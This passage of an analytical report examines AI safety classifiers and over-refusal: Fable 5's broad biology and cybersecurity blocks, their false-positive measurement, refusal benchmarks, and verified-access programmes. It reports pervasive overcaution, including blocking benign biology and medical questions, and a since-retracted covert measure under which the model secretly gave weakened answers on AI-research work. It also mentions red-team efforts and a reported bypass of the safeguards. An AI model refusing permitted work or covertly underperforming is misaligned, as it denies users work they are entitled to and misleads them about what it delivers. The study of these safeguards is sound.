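| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
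| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow, though some mistaken blocks occur |

A penetration tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Under these rules, the classifier should block the tester as well as an intruder, so Anthropic counts a block on the tester as correct. It counts a block as a "false positive" only when the classifier was not supposed to stop the request, so its false positive figures leave out many legitimate professionals whose requests are blocked.

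The developer next needs examples of both permitted and prohibited use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes this step for cybersecurity. The company gathered exchanges that broke its rules and varied them to resemble the evasion attempts that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by automated testers. Training adjusts the classifier until its classifications mostly match the labels on such examples. The classifier can then sort unlabelled requests, but only by their resemblance to the examples, so it can flag a harmless question because it shares vocabulary with a dangerous one.

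Classifiers of this kind usually give each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. If scores run from 0 to 1 and represent the chance that a request is dangerous, a threshold of 0.5 blocks only requests that are more likely dangerous than not, while a threshold of 0.1 also blocks many that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier, because narrowly getting past it may release only answers that were probably harmless.

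Fable 5.1 checks cybersecurity requests in two stages. A probe (a detector attached to the model's internal activity) screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those exchanges, and the system uses both verdicts to determine whether to block. The second stage reduces false alarms but can also miss some dangerous requests that the probe caught. For example, if the probe passes on 5% of harmless requests and the language model blocks a tenth of those, the system blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. If the probe catches 98% of dangerous requests and the language model catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

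### What the user gets instead

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older Claude Opus model, and the app tells the user about the switch. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 through its API, or programming interface, have to set up any fallback themselves. By default, the API blocks the flagged request and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

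This difference caused trouble for independent testers of AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that most of them used the API, where a flagged test question produced no answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead, but only a separate log entry recorded the switch. An evaluator who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

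When a fallback works smoothly, the user loses only what the stronger model would have added, so the gap between the two models determines both the burden on users and the protection against misuse. A pupil asking about cell division loses almost nothing because the older model can answer too, but for the same reason, blocking the question prevents almost no misuse. A scientist designing a protein may lose a great deal, and so would someone designing a weapon.

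With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers. It uses the records to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. Like the pharmacy logbook, the retention rule applies to every user, whatever their purpose. Some customers objected, and claudefa.st reports that with Fable 5.1 Anthropic offered eligible customers an exemption while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud.

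### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. The company said it blocked a much wider range with Fable 5 because it was concerned about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

An exercise in the Fable 5 system card illustrates that improvement. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than any of the expert pairs. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample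 was very small, however, and because no pair worked without AI, the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

Anthropic concluded that the underlying model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for its earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams.

Anthropic also chose the broad block because it estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the block took little from biologists, who could keep using the Opus models they already had while everyone else got the new model sooner. Cold sufferers were worse off in this respect, because the pharmacy rules restricted a product they had been able to buy off the shelf.

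The block looks like a greater burden if Anthropic would otherwise have launched with the older, narrow classifier. In that case, biologists lost whatever Fable 5 could have added to their work, in return for a reduction in risk that Anthropic did not quantify. Users faced the original block for about 40 days before Anthropic narrowed the classifier on August 7, not counting June 12 to July 1, when the company suspended the model for a different reason.

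Anthropic's argument is weakest for the most powerful adversaries. In August, one reason it gave for caution was that several governments probably maintain weapons programmes. But it concedes in its system card that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. A classifier on the public service can't stop anyone from using a stolen copy, so it protects mainly against people who can't steal the model or don't try. Anthropic had no indication that states were making such a theft a priority.

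### Giraffes and other blocked questions

Users soon noticed how broad the block was. The commentator thezvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Complaints cannot show how often this happened, but a small outside test gives some idea. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the pseudonymous user seconds0, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The test is undated, but its results are consistent with the settings used at launch.

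| Subject (15 questions each) | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The questions that Fable 5 blocked included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about how infrared light helps chemists study molecules. Each block produced an error message instead of a fallback, even though the test ran through Claude Code. According to seconds0, one such error can halt a larger automated job.

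The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because half of the subjects were close to biology or chemistry. The result for high-school biology, 15 blocks in a row, is more informative. If the classifier blocked only 80% of such questions, the chance of that happening would be about 3.5%. The tester also concludes that the classifier was stricter with school biology than with virology, but the difference is only four questions and could be due to chance.

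### Fewer than 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is compatible with a nearly complete block on biology. If one session in 25 involved biology or chemistry and the classifier interrupted all of them, the safeguards would trigger in only 4% of sessions overall. Biologists would be unable to use the model for their work, while users in unrelated fields, such as tax accountants, might never encounter the safeguards.

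The length of a session also matters, as Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out. A session can contain one request or hundreds. If each request has the same small chance *p* of triggering the safeguards, the chance of at least one interruption in a session of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 5% of sessions with 20 requests run into a fallback. Then *p* is about one in 390, and a session with 200 requests has a 40% chance of at least one interruption. Real requests are not independent, since someone who asks one question about proteins will probably ask more, so the true figure could be well below 40%. But Anthropic advertised Fable 5 especially for long and complex tasks, and an average over all sessions may understate how often such tasks are interrupted.

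The 5% figure is also not a false positive rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop and is a share of sessions, not of legitimate requests.

### What the 85% reduction measures

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% across its products. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. Users could now expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

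Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The update therefore did little for researchers, who had lost the most. It helped people with everyday questions, who had lost the least because an older model could already answer most of them. Anthropic's proposed solution for researchers is vetted access rather than a better classifier.

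A developer can reduce fallbacks by training a classifier to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, or by blocking less. The 85% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on requests Anthropic wanted to stop. A new classifier that produces 150 fallbacks might still stop all 100 of those requests along with 50 harmless questions, or it might stop only 60 of them along with 90 harmless questions. Both results are an 85% reduction, but in the second case 40 requests that the old classifier would have stopped get through.

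Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement does not include how often it failed to trigger or what share of biology questions still led to a fallback. An 85% reduction from a very high level can still leave a noticeable number of fallbacks. According to Constantin, one user joked after the announcement that Fable 5 still would not explain where babies come from.

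The test may also have missed people who had given up asking. A biologist who learned in June that Fable 5 did not answer biology questions had little reason to keep sending them. If Anthropic measured the reduction on requests from July, both the old count and the new one would omit the questions those users no longer sent, much as the pharmacy records leave out customers who stopped asking.

### Cybersecurity blocks rise and then fall

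Security specialists had similar complaints at launch. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Yet none of the 15 computer-security questions in seconds0's test triggered them. The classifier may have reacted to practical tasks but not to textbook questions, which would fit Anthropic's decision to treat education as a benign use.

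Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Before service resumed on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new version also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

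By Anthropic's own account, the stricter classifier added little direct protection despite these extra false alarms. In the company's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic considered the work routine defence. The classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, since the suspension had cut off every user. In that case, the size of the safety margin depended on both what officials would accept and how much harm the blocks would prevent.

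Fable 5.1 reversed much of the increase. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, according to a statement Kelly quotes on the blog of the software company Waxell. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but that is a different claim because some interventions are correct.

The improvement is measured against the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those are the safeguards in use since July, part of the improvement only reversed that month's increase in false positives. But the system card for Fable 5.1 also reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, so the new safeguards did more than restore the original level.

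Some of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The classifier therefore uses the form of the code, which it can observe, as a proxy for the user's intention, as purchase caps used the number of grams. The proxy is similarly rough, because much source code is public and some legitimate researchers study compiled programs.

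Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity work than earlier models. In Anthropic's own comparison, the new classifier blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifier, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic released the next version on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It also describes expanded programmes that let organisations apply for the less restricted version.

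### The limits users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them. In the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on these requests. Biologists got a notice when their questions triggered a fallback, but AI researchers would get deliberately weakened answers without being told.

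Anthropic introduced the restriction because it thought Fable 5 could help other companies build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It worried about speeding up AI development in general and about helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

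There was an outcry despite the small number, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Within a day or so of the launch, Anthropic admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On June 11 it revised the system card, which now describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

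Hiding a restriction appeals to developers because people who don't know they have hit a limit won't try to get around it. But it also affects legitimate users, who would know to try another tool if they saw a refusal. When the restriction is hidden, they may trust the weak answer and abandon a good idea, or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. Shoppers who took phenylephrine without knowing that it did not work had the same problem.

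A hidden limit also makes errors harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem wrong and uses their feedback to refine its classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't notice. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of how many requests the measure would affect, and it did not include how many of those would come from people doing something other than what the measure targeted. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined these classifiers.

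Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for advanced AI research while obstructing everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the limit visible did not answer this objection, which applies equally to an open refusal. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the competitors it would slow down, and the company is not a neutral judge of that.

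### Refusal rates and missed misuse

Anthropic also publishes a much lower figure for over-refusal. In tests with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% in the Claude.ai app. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers used in its public product, so the rates count only the model's own refusals. The classifiers could still block almost every question a biology student asks, even with a model whose reported refusal rate is 0.01%.

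An advantage of these tests is that they have a counterpart for harmful requests. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of those requests, and Fable 5 to 3.1%. In the app, which adds safety instructions to each conversation, both models did so for about 0.5%. Anthropic grades these answers strictly and counts some that discourage drug use but contain too much practical detail, so the figures probably overstate the danger. Still, a slight fall in unnecessary refusals came with a rise in harmful answers. The reverse happened with Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

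Anthropic reports that its cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 flagged every harmful test example. A perfect score suggests that the test is now too easy to reveal remaining weaknesses. Outside testers provide a harder check because they adapt when a request fails. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Both results suggest strong safeguards, although real attackers may have more time or different methods.

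Anthropic's August announcement contains no such figures for biology, the field in which the company considers misuse potentially catastrophic. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the details of its biology tests private, since a list of weak spots would help people trying to misuse its models. But a single overall percentage would reveal far less, and the company already publishes one for cybersecurity.

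## How is over-refusal measured, and what do the measures miss?

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests sent through the API. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases sent through the same API. The gap is partly due to Anthropic running its tests without the classifiers. But the choice of requests also matters, so much that a refusal rate means little without knowing what people asked.

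### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Most research on over-refusal uses collections of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) identifies XSTest as the first dedicated test, with 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those trained more heavily for safety tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

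In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of over-refusal inside three open models. They trained simple detectors to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones using only the models' internal activity. The detectors did this well, but they also classified harmless OR-Bench prompts as malicious. If these harmless prompts look like malicious ones inside a model, training it to refuse malicious prompts will tend to make it refuse the harmless ones too. One defence in their comparison cut the success rate of attacks on a Llama model to about 5%, but the model then refused 76% of the harmless test prompts.

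Other researchers have built medical versions of these tests, including CARES and Health-ORSC-Bench. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) names both but uses "over-refusal" differently. It asks models to judge cancer treatment recommendations and counts a failure to label one "partially supported" as over-refusal, even when the model was too lenient and called it fully supported. Over-refusal rates from two papers can therefore measure almost entirely different things.

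XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. Ordinary users seldom send such prompts, so the scores are a poor measure of how often those users get refused. The scores might still be useful for ranking safeguards, if the safeguards that do best on these prompts also do best on ordinary ones.

### The same filters on different prompts

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) introduces a safety filter of the same name and compares it with rival filters on both benchmarks and on two collections of more ordinary requests. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and WildChat contains people's conversations with a chatbot. The table gives the share of prompts that five of the filters blocked.

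| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |

Of the five filters, YuFeng-XGuard blocked the fewest OR-Bench prompts but nearly the most WildChat prompts. GradSafe did worst on XSTest and best on WildChat. A developer choosing a filter by XSTest score would pick WildGuard, and one using OR-Bench would pick YuFeng-XGuard.

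The WildChat column uses requests from real users, who sometimes ask for harmful things, so unless the testers removed those requests, some of the blocks were correct. A filter may also have a low block rate because it misses many harmful prompts. GradSafe was worse than most of the other filters at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models. It concludes that over-refusal is "consistently worse" on XSTest than on ordinary queries from Open Assistant, a collection of chatbot conversations, but its results are less consistent than that. With no defence, two of the six models refused outright more of the ordinary queries than of the XSTest prompts. One defence, which blocks text whose wording is statistically unusual, led the models to refuse 43% to 45% of the ordinary queries but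 only 12% to 20% of XSTest. This may be because real people type fragments and misspell words, while benchmark prompts are written in tidy sentences.

Tests on real work can give much lower figures. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added written security rules to the instructions of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. They gave six models 731 descriptions of legitimate programming tasks. With rules drawn from known attacks, the models refused 0.14% on average, or about one task each. The highest rate was 16.3%, or about 119 tasks, for one model given rules drawn from an agent's past failures. The researchers think those rules used broader warning signs, which ordinary tasks can share. They recorded only whether a model declined after reading the description, so they would have missed refusals later in the work.

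### What happens when safeguards are stacked

Developers often use several safeguards together. If any one of them can stop a request, the false refusals add up. Suppose safeguard *i* wrongly refuses a share *pᵢ* of harmless prompts, and the safeguards make their mistakes independently. The share that at least one of them refuses is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around an open model from 2023. The model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts with no safeguard, and between 8% and 39% with one safeguard at a time. If the safeguards made mistakes independently, all seven together would be expected to refuse 81%. But they made many of the same mistakes, and only 60% of the prompts were refused in at least one of the separate tests.

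When the researchers ran the seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Some of the safeguards change the model's instructions or alter the prompt, and the others then judge the result. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the full stack refused all but two. The gap between 60% and 83% is more useful than the 83% figure, because it means that a developer can't work out the burden on users by testing each safeguard separately. The 83% isn't a guide to commercial systems, because the model is old and few companies would use this stack.

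The same experiment also shows that refusal rates can depend heavily on the test set. One of the safeguards was a probe of the model's internal activity, which the researchers had set to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. On the 100 harmless prompts, adding that probe raised refusals from 8% to 26%.

In a two-stage check like the one on Fable 5.1, the second safeguard reduces false refusals. In *PGuard*, the first filter alone flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca's everyday instructions, and 0.056% remained blocked after a second filter reviewed the flagged answers.

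### Biologists

To see how models respond to biologists, Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three. Each set describes the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. In May 2026 they sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

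| Model | Refusals, ordinary human proteins | Refusals, toxins and most controlled organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. For ordinary human proteins, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. How often a biologist is refused therefore depends heavily on their specialty and on which company's model their laboratory uses.

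Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusals in the first column from those in the second. Grok scores highest, and Claude Opus falls from 0.67 to 0.23 between versions 4.5 and 4.7. The score treats every refusal in the second column as correct, although those requests also describe legitimate research, such as designing a molecule that binds to a toxin, which could help scientists develop an antidote. The researchers add that the stricter Opus 4.7 was no better at detecting risky requests, but Opus 4.5 already refused all of them, along with all 15 plainly harmful requests in a separate test, so neither test could have shown an improvement. The rise in refusals on harmless proteins is much stronger evidence of over-refusal.

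### Clinicians

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on eight collections of medical and biomedical questions in July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology classifier. Fable 5 refused no questions in two of the collections, both about medical scans. On the other six, its refusal rate ranged from 8.0% for specialist questions with images to 99.4% for rare-disease cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases.

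The refusal rate was 28% across all 6,845 questions, but it would have been 14.5% without the rare-disease cases. In one set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, 92% of the refusals were on basic science, such as anatomy and pharmacology, rather than patient care, so a medical student would have been refused far more often than a doctor on a ward.

Other medical tests found far fewer refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 conversations about mental health and Claude Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6%), while 18 other models refused none. Opus 5's refusals were concentrated in questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care.

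*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot. The 2026 paper reports that they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. It describes over-refusal as "rare" because most of the models refused fewer than one instruction in ten, but a patient whose robot refused about one harmless request in eight might not consider that rare.

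### Cyber defenders

All of these tests use questions that someone wrote or collected for testing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,390 requests from a contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and an open Llama model 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. These figures count vague answers as refusals, and the models are old.

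The researchers emphasise that requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.7 times as often as others. However, the published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such words and that these requests accounted for about one refusal in eight, so most refusals had some other cause. The researchers also found that such words predicted refusal poorly compared with the overall meaning of the request.

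Students who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). They may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a request was already delicate. But when the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably made refusals more likely. The models had no way to check them, and attackers make the same claim.

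### How an average hides a concentrated burden

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions could be accurate even if nearly all biology requests were blocked, because an overall rate is a weighted average. If group *i* sends a share *wᵢ* of all requests and is refused at a rate *rᵢ*, the overall rate is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ*.

An improved average can mislead in the same way. Suppose virologists send one request in a thousand, and a classifier blocks all of their requests and 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall block rate is 0.3%. If the developer then halves the rate for everyone else, the overall rate falls by a third, to 0.2%, but virologists still can't use the model. Anthropic's 85% reduction in biology fallbacks may follow a similar pattern, since it left professional research largely blocked.

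The hidden group may be defined by language rather than profession. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions to GPT-4o in each of nine languages. The model refused 16 times (0.44%), including 8 times in Zulu, 6 in Swahili and none in English. These rates are all low, but a company that tested only in English would have found no problem.

Developers could publish separate refusal rates for each profession and kind of task. They would need enough requests from each group, because with 100 requests and a true refusal rate of 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by ten percentage points in either direction.

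### What a refusal rate leaves out

Even an accurate refusal rate for each profession would count every refusal as the same loss. Okonkwo and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much the losses differ. Older models answered about 95% of the licensing-exam questions correctly, so a user who got an older model's answer instead of Fable 5's would lose very little. On a harder set of specialist questions, Fable 5 refused 305 and got 66% of the rest right, while Opus 4.8 got 53% of the whole set right. If the refused questions were typical of the set, refusing them outright lost about 200 correct answers, while sending them to Opus 4.8 would have lost about 40.

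Correct exam answers are a poor measure of a model's value to users. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing the possible harm of a request against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users would make it. Benefit is the right thing to consider, though frequency can be misleading. Doctors seldom need help with a rare metabolic disease, but when they do, an answer may matter a great deal.

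Refusal rates can also miss weakened answers. In Weidener and colleagues' test, the models refused 20% of requests about ordinary human proteins and gave incomplete or evasive answers to about another 18%. A simple refusal rate counts most of that 18% as successes.

The rate also doesn't measure the time people spend trying again. Three refusals may come from three scientists who each gave up at once, or from one who spent an afternoon rewording a question. Rewording often fails. When Okonkwo and colleagues rewrote the prompt for the refused rare-disease cases in more neutral terms, Fable 5 still refused 91% of them.

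A single refusal can do more harm when the model is working as an agent, because it can stop a long task. Weidener and colleagues cite an experiment in which three of six models refused every protein-design task they received as agents. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a network may fail silently where a person would have rephrased the request. A refusal at the fortieth of fifty steps can waste all the earlier work, yet it counts as only one refusal.

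The refusal rate can fall because users who were refused stop using the model. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests a day, including 100 from biologists, and blocks 80 of the biologists' requests and no others. The refusal rate is 8%. If half of the biologists switch to another company's model, the first model blocks 40 of 950 requests, and its rate falls to about 4% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The figures also leave out people who heard about the blocks and never tried the model, just as pharmacy boards rarely heard from patients who gave up on pseudoephedrine.

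### Borrowing study designs from the pharmacy

Three study designs from cold-medicine research could fill some of these gaps. This is a proposal, and each design would need data that the over-refusal tests did not collect.

A choice experiment could measure how large a discount people want in return for more refusals, as the pharmacy experiment tried to do for counter sales. Researchers would ask biologists, clinicians and security testers to choose between AI subscriptions that differ in price, ability, the share of work requests refused, and whether a refused request goes to a weaker model. They would need a few hundred participants from each profession, recruited through employers or professional societies rather than a general survey site. They should keep the option of buying nothing, which the pharmacy researchers left out of their analysis, because it represents the users who would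 leave. To discourage careless answers, they could give each participant one of the subscriptions that participant chose and deduct its price from the participant's fee.

Introducing a new classifier to some accounts before others would measure what users do instead of what they say. Unlike states, which adopted their sales limits at different times for their own reasons, a developer can choose at random which accounts get the classifier first. It could then compare finished tasks, time spent and cancelled subscriptions between the two groups. This requires activity records for each account, the user's field of work, and some sign of whether a task was finished. Delaying a stricter safeguard would leave some accounts open to misuse, so the design suits loosening a safeguard when the developer already considers the change safe. Some users would also borrow a colleague's account, which would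 make the effect look smaller than it is.

Without random assignment, researchers could use the difference-in-differences method from the studies of state sales limits, with accountants as the comparison group for biologists. The result would be unreliable if, for example, a rival released a biology model at about the same time.

The simplest design compares use before and after a change, as with the Mississippi sales figures. Fable 5 blocked biology from its first day, so there is no earlier period to compare with, but researchers could compare use before and after the block was loosened on August 7. They would count every biology question sent, whether or not the classifier blocked it. If users had stopped asking, the count should have risen over the following weeks as they learned of the change. Counting biology questions sent to an older Claude model would help separate this effect from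 any rise caused by the start of the school year.

Researchers would need records from outside the company to find out where the missing users went. Services such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, could see whether biologists moved to a competitor. GAO lacked this kind of evidence for Mississippi. A short survey of people who cancelled could cover those who stopped using AI for the work altogether.

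Researchers have to plan such a study before the rule changes. Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days, so unless it saved counts of July's biology questions, the baseline for the August comparison may already be gone.

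## Does verifying users reduce the burden?

The student defenders whom Campbell and colleagues studied gained nothing by saying that they had permission, which the model could not check but the company that runs it can. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model. If a request does not reveal its purpose, the provider can verify the user's identity and loosen the safeguards for people who pass.

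How much this helps depends on how well the check separates the two groups. Suppose 1,000 security professionals and ten attackers want help that the ordinary classifier blocks, and a check admits 700 of the professionals and one attacker. The 700 can now work, and the other 300 are where they started, minus the time they spent applying. The one attacker is better off than before. If the check admits a share *p* of legitimate applicants and a share *q* of misusers, then

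odds that an admitted user is a misuser = odds among applicants × *q*/*p*.

In the example, the odds fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 700. A check that attackers pass as easily as everyone else doesn't change the odds and only wastes people's time.

Providers combine three kinds of check. An identity check establishes who holds the account, which deters people who won't give their names. A need check asks whether that person's work requires the restricted capability. Monitoring tracks what people do after they gain access, and only it can catch someone who has a real name and a suitable job but misuses the capability.

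### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's classifiers sent cybersecurity requests that looked risky to an older model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that this would affect "a very small portion of traffic", though security professionals were likely to be overrepresented in that portion. Individuals could have fewer requests rerouted if they passed an automated identity check. Teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

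In April OpenAI added more tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. At first only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use the new model.

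By May there were three levels of access to the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests. The first is for a demonstration attack on a publicly documented flaw, which a defender might use to confirm that a repair works. The ordinary model declines, but the same model with trusted access writes the demonstration. The second is to try the attack on a live system. Ordinary trusted access does not cover that, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, does it. OpenAI says this version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so its users mostly gained permission to use the model for more tasks.

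An attacker who steals a verified account skips all of these checks, so OpenAI tightened its login rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. Members without one drop to standard access. OpenAI checks identity through an outside company, Persona, using a government ID and other signals such as the condition of the user's device.

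### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

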